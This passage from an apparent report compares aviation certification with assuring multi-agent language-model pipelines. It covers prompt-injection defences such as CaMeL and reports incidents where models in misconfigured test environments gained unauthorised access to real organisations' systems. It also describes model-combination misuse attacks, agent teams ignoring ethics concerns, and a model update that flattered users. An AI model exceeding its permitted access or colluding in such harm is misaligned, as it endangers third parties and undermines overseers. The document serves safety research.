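The program accepts the false price of €70 as valid, so the published average falls to (120 + 140 + 70) ÷ 3 = €110. A policy that blocks untrusted data can't help, because every price comes from a hotel's page. The reviewer finds no discrepancy because it compares the table with the prices that the reader recorded. The company could reject any price that has fallen by more than half in a week, which would catch €70 but not €100. The hotel could also have listed a false price on its page, without any prompt injection. Aircraft partitioning has the same limit, as the wrong airspeed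 example shows.

The boundary also limits how the reader can use honest pages. If a page includes a note that the rates above are last year's, the reader can take that into account when it chooses a number. But if the note is that this year's rates are on another page, the reader can't go there unless the coder included a step for following links, and that step would let a hostile page influence where the reader goes next.

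### When the settings are wrong

All these designs depend on their settings, such as the list of tools each model may use, the labels on incoming data and the open network connections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which one such setting was wrong and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were being tested for hacking skills in environments built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

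The instruction was only text in the models' contexts, whereas the network setting could have enforced the boundary. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also faults the models for disregarding evidence that they were on the real internet and pursuing their tasks recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because its systems were reachable from the test network. The wrong setting therefore removed the barrier and also helped mislead the model about what it was allowed to do.

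The mistake was hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three incidents on 30 July. A fourth incident, from January, was found only in August because the original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some that involved internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

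The isolation barrier itself can also fail, even when the settings are right. The July report mentions that OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A British government test also led to unauthorised actions, but this was not an isolation failure, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

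In aviation, configuration data get the same scrutiny as software, and an aircraft with an invalid configuration should not fly. A test environment that followed this principle would try to reach an outside address before every exercise and would not start if it succeeded. The company running the tests would also have to verify the partner's settings, just as an aircraft applicant remains responsible for its suppliers' work. Anthropic says it has since hardened its environments and set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

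### Narrow tasks and general agents

The strongest designs stop nearly every attack in these tests, but they also prevent agents from completing some tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the models. It is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to the time CaMeL spends writing programs, regenerating them after errors and calling the quarantined model.

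Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 tasks involving industrial equipment. Using CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before it saw the data. In some cases, an agent returned data for the wrong machine or dates, and the program continued because it had no check for this.

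Isolation may still be worth the trouble for a company using a strong model. In the same researchers' attack tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. They warn against relying on this result because their benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, whereas the large public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran produced successful attacks on every model. CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't depend on whether a model recognises a new attack.

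Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that these designs are a good trade-off for agents with limited jobs, such as screening job applications or answering customers' questions. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. The hotel pipeline's job is limited, since its steps are the same every week and there is rarely a good reason for it to take instructions from a hotel.

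The case against isolation is that people want general agents because they respond to what they find. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, the instructions are in the data, and a planner that can't read them can't plan the work. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Only 2 of the 40 office tasks fall in this group, compared with 16 of the 37 banking and Slack tasks. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were by design, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file and the policy blocked the payment.

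Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are even harder to isolate, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. The planner's programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. The isolated agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without isolation. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer them onto a branch that led to a malicious website.

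Better planners should partly reduce this drawback, because they can write programs that cover more situations and contain fewer errors. But they can't write in advance the steps that a stranger's text will later specify. When a task consists of following such text, the user has to approve the steps, trust the source or accept weaker isolation.

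## If the models were isolated, could their combination still do harm?

Partitioning stops interactions that nobody intended, but intended ones can also do harm. Suppose the hotel company adds a pricing service, in which a fourth model sets each client hotel's rate at 5% above the city average in the published table. If every hotel in a city subscribes, the reader finds higher rates the next week, the average rises, and the fourth model raises the rates again. An average of €140 reaches about €228 after ten weeks:

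**140 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 228**

The reader model copies the prices accurately, the coder model averages them correctly, and only numbers pass between the models. Guests still pay 63% more, despite the perfect isolation. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed, so checking components can't replace checking the system.

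In aviation, the safety assessment of the whole aircraft covers such cases, and it starts from a known list of functions and failure conditions. The company could draw up a similar list for the hotel pipeline, because the pipeline has one job. A general-purpose agent does whatever its user asks, so its developer has no fixed list of functions.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe pair. As a simpler illustration, suppose two agents share an account with a €1,000 limit and each can spend up to €600. Neither can break the limit alone, but together they can. The proof shows that safe agents don't guarantee a safe system, but it doesn't show how common unsafe pairs are. An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular pair is safe.

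### One model that refuses and one that can't

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration with real models. The attacker has a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that complies but does poor work, and gives the capable model the difficult, harmless part of a job and the weak model the easy, harmful part. The attacker doesn't have to trick the capable model, because it never produces anything harmful. Isolating the models would make no difference, because the attacker carries the text from one to the other.

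In the main test, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The test had 300 cases, and GPT-4 judged the results. Jones and colleagues also had each weak model do both parts of the job, to find out whether dividing the work was enough by itself.

| Weak model | Alone, in one step | Alone, doing both parts | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
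| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0%, whether or not it divided the work. Dividing the work didn't help the two Mistral models when each did both parts itself, so the gain came from the second model.

The other tasks followed the same pattern. For explicit images, the pair succeeded in up to 54% of cases, while neither model managed more than 12% alone. For hacking scripts, the best pair reached 21.5%, while its weaker member reached 10.8% alone. In a test with simulated social media users, a pair also wrote more effective manipulative posts than either member alone. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model generated the programming questions and that GPT-4 is an imperfect judge. They also didn't try every way to bypass the capable model's refusals, so for some tasks an attacker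 might have done better with that model alone.

This is weaker evidence about composability than it appears. Claude 3 Opus was safe because it refused, but Llama 2 70B was safe mainly because it wasn't capable enough. It stayed safe only as long as nobody gave it good code to edit. The experiment has no condition in which the good code comes from a human programmer or a textbook. The weak model would probably have done as well with that code. If so, the result shows only that more capability was available, since neither model's presence changed how the other behaved.

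The result still matters for separate acceptance. If a supplier reports that "this model cannot do X", the finding applies to the model with whatever help it had during the test. It shouldn't earn credit unless the conditions of use also cover that help.

Later work extended the method. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a weak model divides a harmful question into harmless-looking ones, a strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The attacker gained modestly on cybersecurity questions and more on biology. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), the attacker trains an open model on a safeguarded model's answers. After that, the attacker needs only the open model, so even perfect isolation between the two would no longer prevent harm.

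### The same model with the work divided

To test composability itself, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only the arrangement. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, did this with 13 arrangements. A malicious user asked for something harmful, and the researchers recorded whether the agents refused, stopped partway or finished. They also gave the same arrangements ordinary tasks, which shows whether a team was simply more capable. These are some of their results for GPT-4o:

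| Arrangement | Browser, harmful tasks completed | Browser, ordinary tasks completed | Coding, harmful tasks completed | Coding, ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58% |
| Planner with one executor | 5% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60% |
| Planner with two specialists | 38% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42% |
| Planner with four specialists | 31% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56% |
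| Four specialists in direct contact | 7% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54% |

The chain of coding agents completed 4.5 times as many harmful tasks as one agent, but one fewer of the 50 ordinary tasks, so extra capability can't explain the increase in harmful ones. A single agent refused 84.4% of the harmful coding requests at the planning stage, while the chain refused 8.1%. Hagag and colleagues think the chain's order of design, coding, review and testing made a harmful request look like a normal specification by the time it reached the later agents.

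No arrangement was safest everywhere. In the browser, agents that communicated directly did less harm than a single agent, perhaps because each could see the whole task. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that outcomes changed greatly when only the order of the agents changed.

Hagag and colleagues also compared private memory with shared memory. Sharing consistently reduced harm in one of six comparisons, increased it in two, and had no clear effect in the other three. Keeping memories separate therefore does not reliably reduce this kind of harm, whatever its effect on prompt injection.

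Isolation can even make the problem worse. A model that receives only a narrow instruction is harder for an attacker to mislead, but it also has less information about the purpose of its work. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) took the subtasks that a planning agent had written for each job and gave the full list to a single copy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet in place of the original instruction. The model had every step, but the list no longer made the user's intention clear, and the success rate of attacks rose from 27.9% to 79.1%.

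Newer models seem better at recognising harm when they see only part of a task. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the harmful coding tasks. But on tasks that involved operating a desktop computer, even strong models became more vulnerable under simple delegation.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, found larger effects in more recent models, but their comparison has flaws. They gave six models 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then with a second copy of the model to delegate to. DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 15 tasks alone and 38 with delegation. However, only the delegating model had instructions that pressured it to finish. When the researchers removed that pressure, DeepSeek carried out 23 tasks with delegation, so about two-thirds of the increase came from the pressure.

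GPT-5's count rose from 11 tasks to 18 with the pressure and 20 without it, so pressure doesn't explain the increase. But the count includes any delegated instruction that the second copy carried out in full, even if the first copy had rewritten it. In the run with pressure, the first copy passed on a clearly harmful instruction only once. Ying and colleagues conclude that the rewritten instructions were often still harmful, but some of the 18 may have been harmless versions of the task.

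Claude Sonnet 4.6's count instead fell from 10 tasks when it worked alone to 2 when it delegated. A warning that the delegating model would be responsible for all its subordinate's actions cut DeepSeek's count from 38 to 11 but raised GPT-5's from 18 to 26. An integrator who had seen the warning work on DeepSeek would have been wrong to rely on it for GPT-5.

### Failures without an attacker

Pipelines also fail when nobody is trying to misuse them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, worked from traces, which are records of what the agents in a team wrote and did. Expert annotators first helped them analyse 150 traces. Agreement between annotators was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. From these traces the researchers derived 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

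- faults in the system's design, such as losing the history of a conversation
- misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring what another has told it
- failures to verify the result

The full collection from Cemri and colleagues has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building teams, labelled by a language model. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the labelling model was 94% accurate against the experts' labels. Cemri and colleagues used case studies to show how the categories could guide repairs, and concluded that the failures need more complex solutions.

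All the traces in the collection come from teams, so they show how teams fail but not whether a single model would have done better. Most of these failures are unfinished or incorrect work, which isn't necessarily harmful. *Ask Your Advisor* adds that some kinds of failure can occur only when agents communicate, so two systems' failure profiles may differ because one system's agents communicate more.

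Isolation changes which failures occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep separate contexts and serve different people. Three of the 14 kinds of failure, including lost conversation history, did not arise there, but others appeared that are possible only when agents have separate contexts or interests.

The list of 14 is also far from complete for software built around agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from GitHub projects, and 63% of them belonged to types with no counterpart among the 14. An engineer assessing a pipeline does not yet have anything like aviation's settled list of failure conditions.

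Two linked studies compared the safety of single agents and teams. The first, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics, ten of them consulting proposals. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than the same model alone. Refusals account for about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them 0.38 on average against 0.72 for those from single agents.

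The transcripts suggest how this happened even though every message used a permitted channel. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethics. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared for the consulting proposals and a hospital task, but stayed the same for a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the two GPT models they tested.

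The second study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), used the hospital task again with newer Claude models. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and an untreated case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

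No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so 95% means treating at least 27. Even if the program treated nobody else, the average would be too high:

**(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445**

A program that kept to $1,000 could treat only 14 patients, half of those with sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between saving more lives and keeping to that limit.

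The tests compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did, missing 16 to 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A good result on one task therefore did little to predict the result on another. The gap on the hospital task had nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 but returned with its successors, although the later teams were organised differently.

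These gaps matter for composability. The teams used the same model as the single agent, but they made a different trade-off rather than building a better program. One can object that the instructions didn't rank the two goals, so the researchers themselves decided that the single agent's choice was right. That judgment seems reasonable, since the trade-off was between fatal errors and a budget.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the hospital gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix harm they had noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after accounting for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each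 run had ended. On the news task, the same behaviours explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including peer review, even when reviewers were told to check safety. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program, and one coder was responsible for the safety of the result and allowed to change any file. This brought the teams back to the single agent's level on the hospital task, but Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the news task.

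### When testing the whole is enough

A company that sells one fixed pipeline might reply that it can test the assembled product, so it doesn't need the safety of each model to carry over to the combination. Srinivasan and colleagues tested assembled systems in much this way, running most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times, and found gaps that tests of a single agent would have missed. Hagag and colleagues also recommend testing each deployment, because the effects vary so much.

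The reply is good if the company controls every model, tool and instruction and none of them changes after the test. The pipeline's job also has to be narrow enough for the company to list the harmful outcomes in advance, and the tests have to include hostile users if the product will have them. The original hotel pipeline could meet these conditions if the model's provider agreed to keep the model fixed.

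However, the company then has to do more testing than if it accepted each model separately. If it is considering three versions of each of its three models, it has 27 complete pipelines to test instead of 9 components. It also has to test the whole pipeline again after every later change.

Testing also doesn't replace the hazard assessment. A one-week trial of the hotel pricing service would find nothing wrong, because every price in the table would be correct. To find a problem, the testers would have to run the service for several weeks with many subscribers in one city, and they would think of that only if somebody had already asked what the service might do to prices.

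Some combinations have no integrator to test them. *Worse Together* (2026) found that group results were worse when each user had a separate agent, and notes that systems that arise on their own may have no team lead to coordinate them. The attacker in Jones and colleagues' experiments likewise chooses the models after their developers have released them. Each new release creates more possible pairs, so Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing a model alongside others throughout its use.

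## Can a language model's behaviour, limits and changes be pinned down well enough for separate acceptance?

A company that tests a complete pipeline needs its models to stay as they were during the test. To accept each model separately, it also needs the model's supplier to specify what the model does, under what conditions, and how it behaves when it fails. Somebody has to assess every change before it takes effect, and one company has to be responsible for the result. Aviation authorities are now deciding what to require of software that learns from data, and their drafts are a closer comparison for language models than rules written for ordinary programs.

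### Aviation's drafts on learned software

DO-178C assumes that engineers write down requirements and can trace the code back to them. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, and nobody can trace its individual weights to a requirement. Engineers also check their tests of ordinary software by measuring how much of the code the tests run, but this check doesn't work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input uses all of its neurons to some degree.

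Four documents try to fill the gap, and none of them is binding:

- EASA's concept paper on AI describes what the agency expects to ask of applicants. The latest final version, Issue 02, dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) has since released a draft of Issue 03.
- NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first proposal for actual rules on AI. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.
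- ED-324, or ARP6983 in the United States, is a standard that EUROCAE is writing with SAE International, an American standards body. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare its place among the other standards to that of DO-297, since both add a layer between the rules for whole systems and those for software and hardware.
- The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, is a strategy. The FAA intends to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules.

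*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports on the progress of EASA's proposal, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the dates for the joint standard.

| Document | Position in late 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, draft Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little or no human intervention |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet answered them in September | Systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them |
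| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Still a draft in October, with a target date of 31 December | Models that don't change in service, for functions up to Level C |
| FAA roadmap | Published, with no detailed rules yet | Models that don't change in service come first |

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before installation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in use. Its first approvals are for learned AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is also limited to learned AI. Under EASA's guidance, training also takes place offline, and the applicant installs a fixed model under configuration control.

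*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of EASA's draft Issue 03, reports that the draft explicitly includes language models. It also leaves room for off-the-shelf models, under strict limits on how critical the function may be. The first issue of ED-324, by contrast, covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Current language models are usually also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. EUROCAE plans a separate report on that technique for June 2027.

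Aircraft makers and airlines are interested in language models mostly as advisers. Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, and the first intended uses are documentation and pilot assistance (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*). The Lufthansa Group presented a study of a troubleshooting assistant at an EASA event.

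### One neural network that got through

Collins Aerospace has agreed with the FAA on how to show that a neural network complies with the rules. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a good altitude, which the pilot is free to ignore. A compact network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a Level D function so that a mistake would have only minor consequences.

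The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, an account of the training data and procedure, and results from testing the network against its requirements. The FAA recorded the agreed method in an issue paper, a document for questions that existing guidance doesn't answer. The network was only one part of a larger program, but the FAA did not relax any requirement for that reason.

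The case suits separate acceptance unusually well because the network takes in a few quantities and returns an altitude, and the older algorithm can presumably calculate the correct altitude for as many test cases as Collins wants. No comparable reference exists for a language model that summarises a web page, since people may disagree about which summary is right.

### Limits in numbers and limits in words

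A learned component's closest equivalent to a usage domain is its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions it is built to handle. In EASA's scheme, the operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the ODD describes them in finer detail for the AI component. EASA treats the two as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least show that the component had been tested for the conditions in which the output arose.

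The FAA uses the same idea to define a model's intended behaviour as its output for inputs inside the ODD, and its unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside it. It also expects the applicant to cover the range of valid inputs with data and to measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

Suppose an altitude adviser has four inputs: weight, altitude, temperature and wind. If its developer divides each into 20 bands, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, which is few enough to have several examples of each. A program on the aircraft can also check whether the current values are in range and switch off the advice if they aren't.

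Text doesn't divide up like this. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could in principle receive this many different pages of 1,000 tokens:

**100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰**

Almost all possible inputs to a language model are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to cover, and nobody knows how to divide them into groups within which a model behaves similarly. Even for simpler components, EASA gives no further guidance on how to define the two domains, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center and others, proposes a table format for writing them down.

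The hotel pipeline's reader could still have a partial usage domain. An ordinary program can check some of its conditions but not others:

| Condition for the reader | Can an ordinary program check it? |
|---|---|
| The page is no longer than 20,000 tokens | Yes |
| The page is in English, French or German | Usually |
| The page resembles the ones in the supplier's tests | Only roughly |
| Nothing on the page is meant to mislead the reader | No |

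The last condition matters most for safety. The company could use another model to look for hidden instructions, but that model would need its own usage domain with the same condition.

### What a system card provides

Developers of leading models publish two kinds of document that an integrator might use instead. A system card reports the developer's tests of one model. A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the developer wants its models to behave, including whose instructions they should prioritize.

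Like a statement of requirements, a model specification lets an integrator know what the developer would count as a defect, but it doesn't guarantee that a model conforms. OpenAI's message-board test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how far a model's behaviour can be from what its developer wants.

A system card often contains a great deal of evidence, but the developer chose the tests to find out what a model can do and how it might cause harm. A usage domain, by contrast, sets out what a user must do to keep the results valid. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reports that few of a benchmark's prompt injections succeeded, but it doesn't list the conditions under which that figure will hold in an integrator's own pipeline.

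A card can also report on a combination that the integrator won't have, such as Fable 5.1 with its filters and the older model that substitutes for it. In avionics, a supplier would have to describe the filters and the substitute as parts of the component, and specify in the usage domain when the substitute takes over.

None of these documents claims to be exhaustive, and the more careful ones state their own gaps. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI admits a gap in the evidence on agents that work for the same user. The hotel pipeline uses such agents, so the company would have to supply that evidence itself.

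General tests are also a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. *Pre-Flight* (2026) has 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations and aviation rules. The best model answered 82.7% correctly, compared with about 95% for aviation professionals in a small, informal quiz. Scores had risen only gradually from about 75% in early 2025, while the same kinds of model improved greatly at mathematics and programming.

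### How the model behaves when it fails

Designers can make other components handle a failure if they know what form it will take. The interface to a hosted model reports some failures reliably. It can return an error when the service is overloaded, or a code showing that the answer reached its maximum length. The orchestrator can then try again or keep last week's value, as an avionics function does when data is missing.

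A wrong answer usually has the same form as a right one. If the reader records €70 for a room that costs €170, the message is still complete, on time and correctly formatted. The supplier could promise only that the reader will return a number or the words "not found". That is a real guarantee if ordinary software enforces it, but it is weak because the number could still be wrong.

A supplier could also promise an error rate, and aviation is moving some way towards this. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds and acceptable error. EASA wants applicants to set numerical limits on how well a model will perform on inputs it has not seen.

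For a narrow job, such a number is easy to obtain. Suppose the reader were wrong on one page in 1,000. Its chance of getting 3,000 randomly chosen pages right in a row would be:

**0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05**

If it gets them all right, the company has fairly good evidence that the true error rate is below one in 1,000. With 500 hotels a week, that would mean at most about one wrong price a fortnight, which is acceptable for a city average.

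The calculation assumes that future pages come from the same population as the tested ones and that errors occur independently. A hotel chain that redesigns its website breaks both assumptions, because the reader may then misread hundreds of pages in the same way. An attacker can also break them deliberately. The rate is therefore valid only within a domain that the company can't describe precisely, so the problem of defining limits remains.

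### Versions, silent changes and retirement

Earlier approval does not carry over automatically when an applicant changes the hardware or software that a learned model runs on, even if the model is the same. EASA requires an impact analysis to establish which assurance objectives need attention again.

Companies that rent a hosted model can usually request it by a general name, which the provider can redirect to its newest version, or "pin" it by naming one dated version. Pinning protects the company from planned upgrades, but not from every change in behaviour. Between August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, although the models had not changed. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different use. Pinning the version would not have protected a customer from these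 faults.

A pinned version also doesn't stay available indefinitely. Providers retire old versions because they need the processors for new ones. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it would retire Claude 3 Opus, the strong model in the experiments of Jones and colleagues, and ended general API access to it the following January. Six months is enough time to rewrite a hotel pipeline, but it is much shorter than the service life of an aircraft, during which the owner expects spare parts and support for every accepted component.

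A model's next version may behave quite differently. The benchmark's prompt injections succeeded less than a third as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. Changes can also be for the worse. The gap between teams and single agents on the hospital task returned after Opus 4.5, though the teams were organised differently. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter its users, which the company's standard pre-release tests had not caught.

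### What an impact analysis could rest on

When a supplier changes an ordinary program, engineers compare the old code with the new and retest the functions that depend on the changed lines. Further training can change weights throughout a language model, and nobody can say which behaviours depend on which weights. An analyst therefore has no sound reason to declare any behaviour unaffected. Coverage doesn't help to select tests either, because every test uses the entire network.

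What remains is the provider's description of the change and a comparison of results. Suppose the hotel company keeps 1,000 pages with known prices. The old reader gets 970 of them right and the new one 982. The improvement of 12 could come about like this:

**970 + 20 newly right − 8 newly wrong = 982**

The company can examine the eight new errors. If they all come from pages that show prices per person, it can add a rule for such pages or keep the old version. It would have missed the problem if it had looked only at the average, and another component might have depended on those pages.

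Such a comparison is good evidence about the behaviours that somebody thought to test, but it can miss others. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fault was in a quality that the standard tests did not measure. An aviation company can reduce this risk by arguing that the rest of its program is unchanged. Because a company with a new model can't make that argument, it has to repeat all its tests of the model and, given the results of the combination experiments, its tests of the pipeline too.

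Retesting is less of a burden for software than it would be for aircraft equipment. Running a thousand pages might take a few minutes, and the company can do it every night. Frequent testing can detect a silent change soon after it happens, but aviation's rules require the assessment before the change. A customer of a hosted model can't insist on that unless its contract says so.

### Who answers for the result

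The FAA's roadmap warns against treating AI as if it were a person. Accountability has to remain with the people and companies that design and develop the system. An aviation applicant can answer for parts it bought because the suppliers give it their data, or at least make the data available to the authority.

The European Union's AI Act makes the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, responsible for the model. A company that builds a system on the model and puts it on the market under its own name is responsible for the system. Since 2 August 2025, model providers have had to give such companies up-to-date documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It must cover matters such as the intended tasks, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means of integration. The European Commission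 has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The documentation resembles part of a usage domain, particularly the limits on inputs. However, it doesn't have to list every condition, and the provider doesn't guarantee that the model will behave in a stated way if the customer respects those conditions.

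Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as a high-risk use. The provider of such a system will have to assess and document the whole product, much as an aviation applicant does. Under amendments made in 2026, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as CV sorting, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) refers to rules that took effect on 2 December 2026. Those rules include a ban on apps that make intimate images of people without their consent, but they do not bring the high-risk duties forward. Comparing hotel prices is not a high-risk use, so the company in the example has no comparable duty to assess its pipeline.

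Aircraft are under a separate arrangement, in which Article 108 of the Act requires aviation law to take account of the high-risk requirements. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. In May 2026 legislators moved machinery to a similar arrangement, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write the safeguards into the machinery rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the delay. They imagine a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They want those who design, manufacture and deploy the machine to be responsible. Those may be three companies, and without the record nobody can show which one was at fault.

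The Act's rule on change is closer to aviation's. It defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider had not planned in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change, and if another company makes the change, that company becomes responsible as the provider. If a developer replaces the model underlying a CV-sorting system, that could well be a substantial modification. The Act requires the model's developer and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. It doesn't set a notice period or give the provider a right to refuse the new model.

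The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a different test for companies that retrain somebody else's general-purpose model. Such a company normally becomes the provider of a model itself only if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Computing power is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much the model's behaviour has changed. A small amount of retraining can change behaviour greatly, and developers rely on this when they train a model to refuse harmful requests. An aviation impact analysis would assess what had changed, however little work the change had taken.

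### The case for a pinned model with a narrow job

Many of these problems come from renting a model for general use. The hotel company could instead download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes, and run it on its own servers. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file, would show that the weights had not changed. No provider could replace the model, put a filter in front of it or retire it. The company could also get the same output every time it repeated an input if it used the same processors throughout and software like that of Thinking Machines Lab, which removes the effect of batch size.

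The company would then control nearly everything it had to answer for. It could treat the weights, instructions, serving software and hardware as one component and test them together. SAE International and EUROCAE similarly define a machine learning constituent as a bounded set of models and the data processing around them, which engineers assess as a single entity. They add that a deployed model is software, which is either correct and qualified or not.

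Narrow jobs make the specification manageable. The reader returns one price, and people can check 3,000 prices by hand. The coder may not need acceptance. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) suggests that an AI tool need not be qualified if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If the coder writes its program once, an engineer can review and test that program like any other, and the coder's reliability no longer matters. This doesn't work for the reader, because verifying every price would mean reading every page again.

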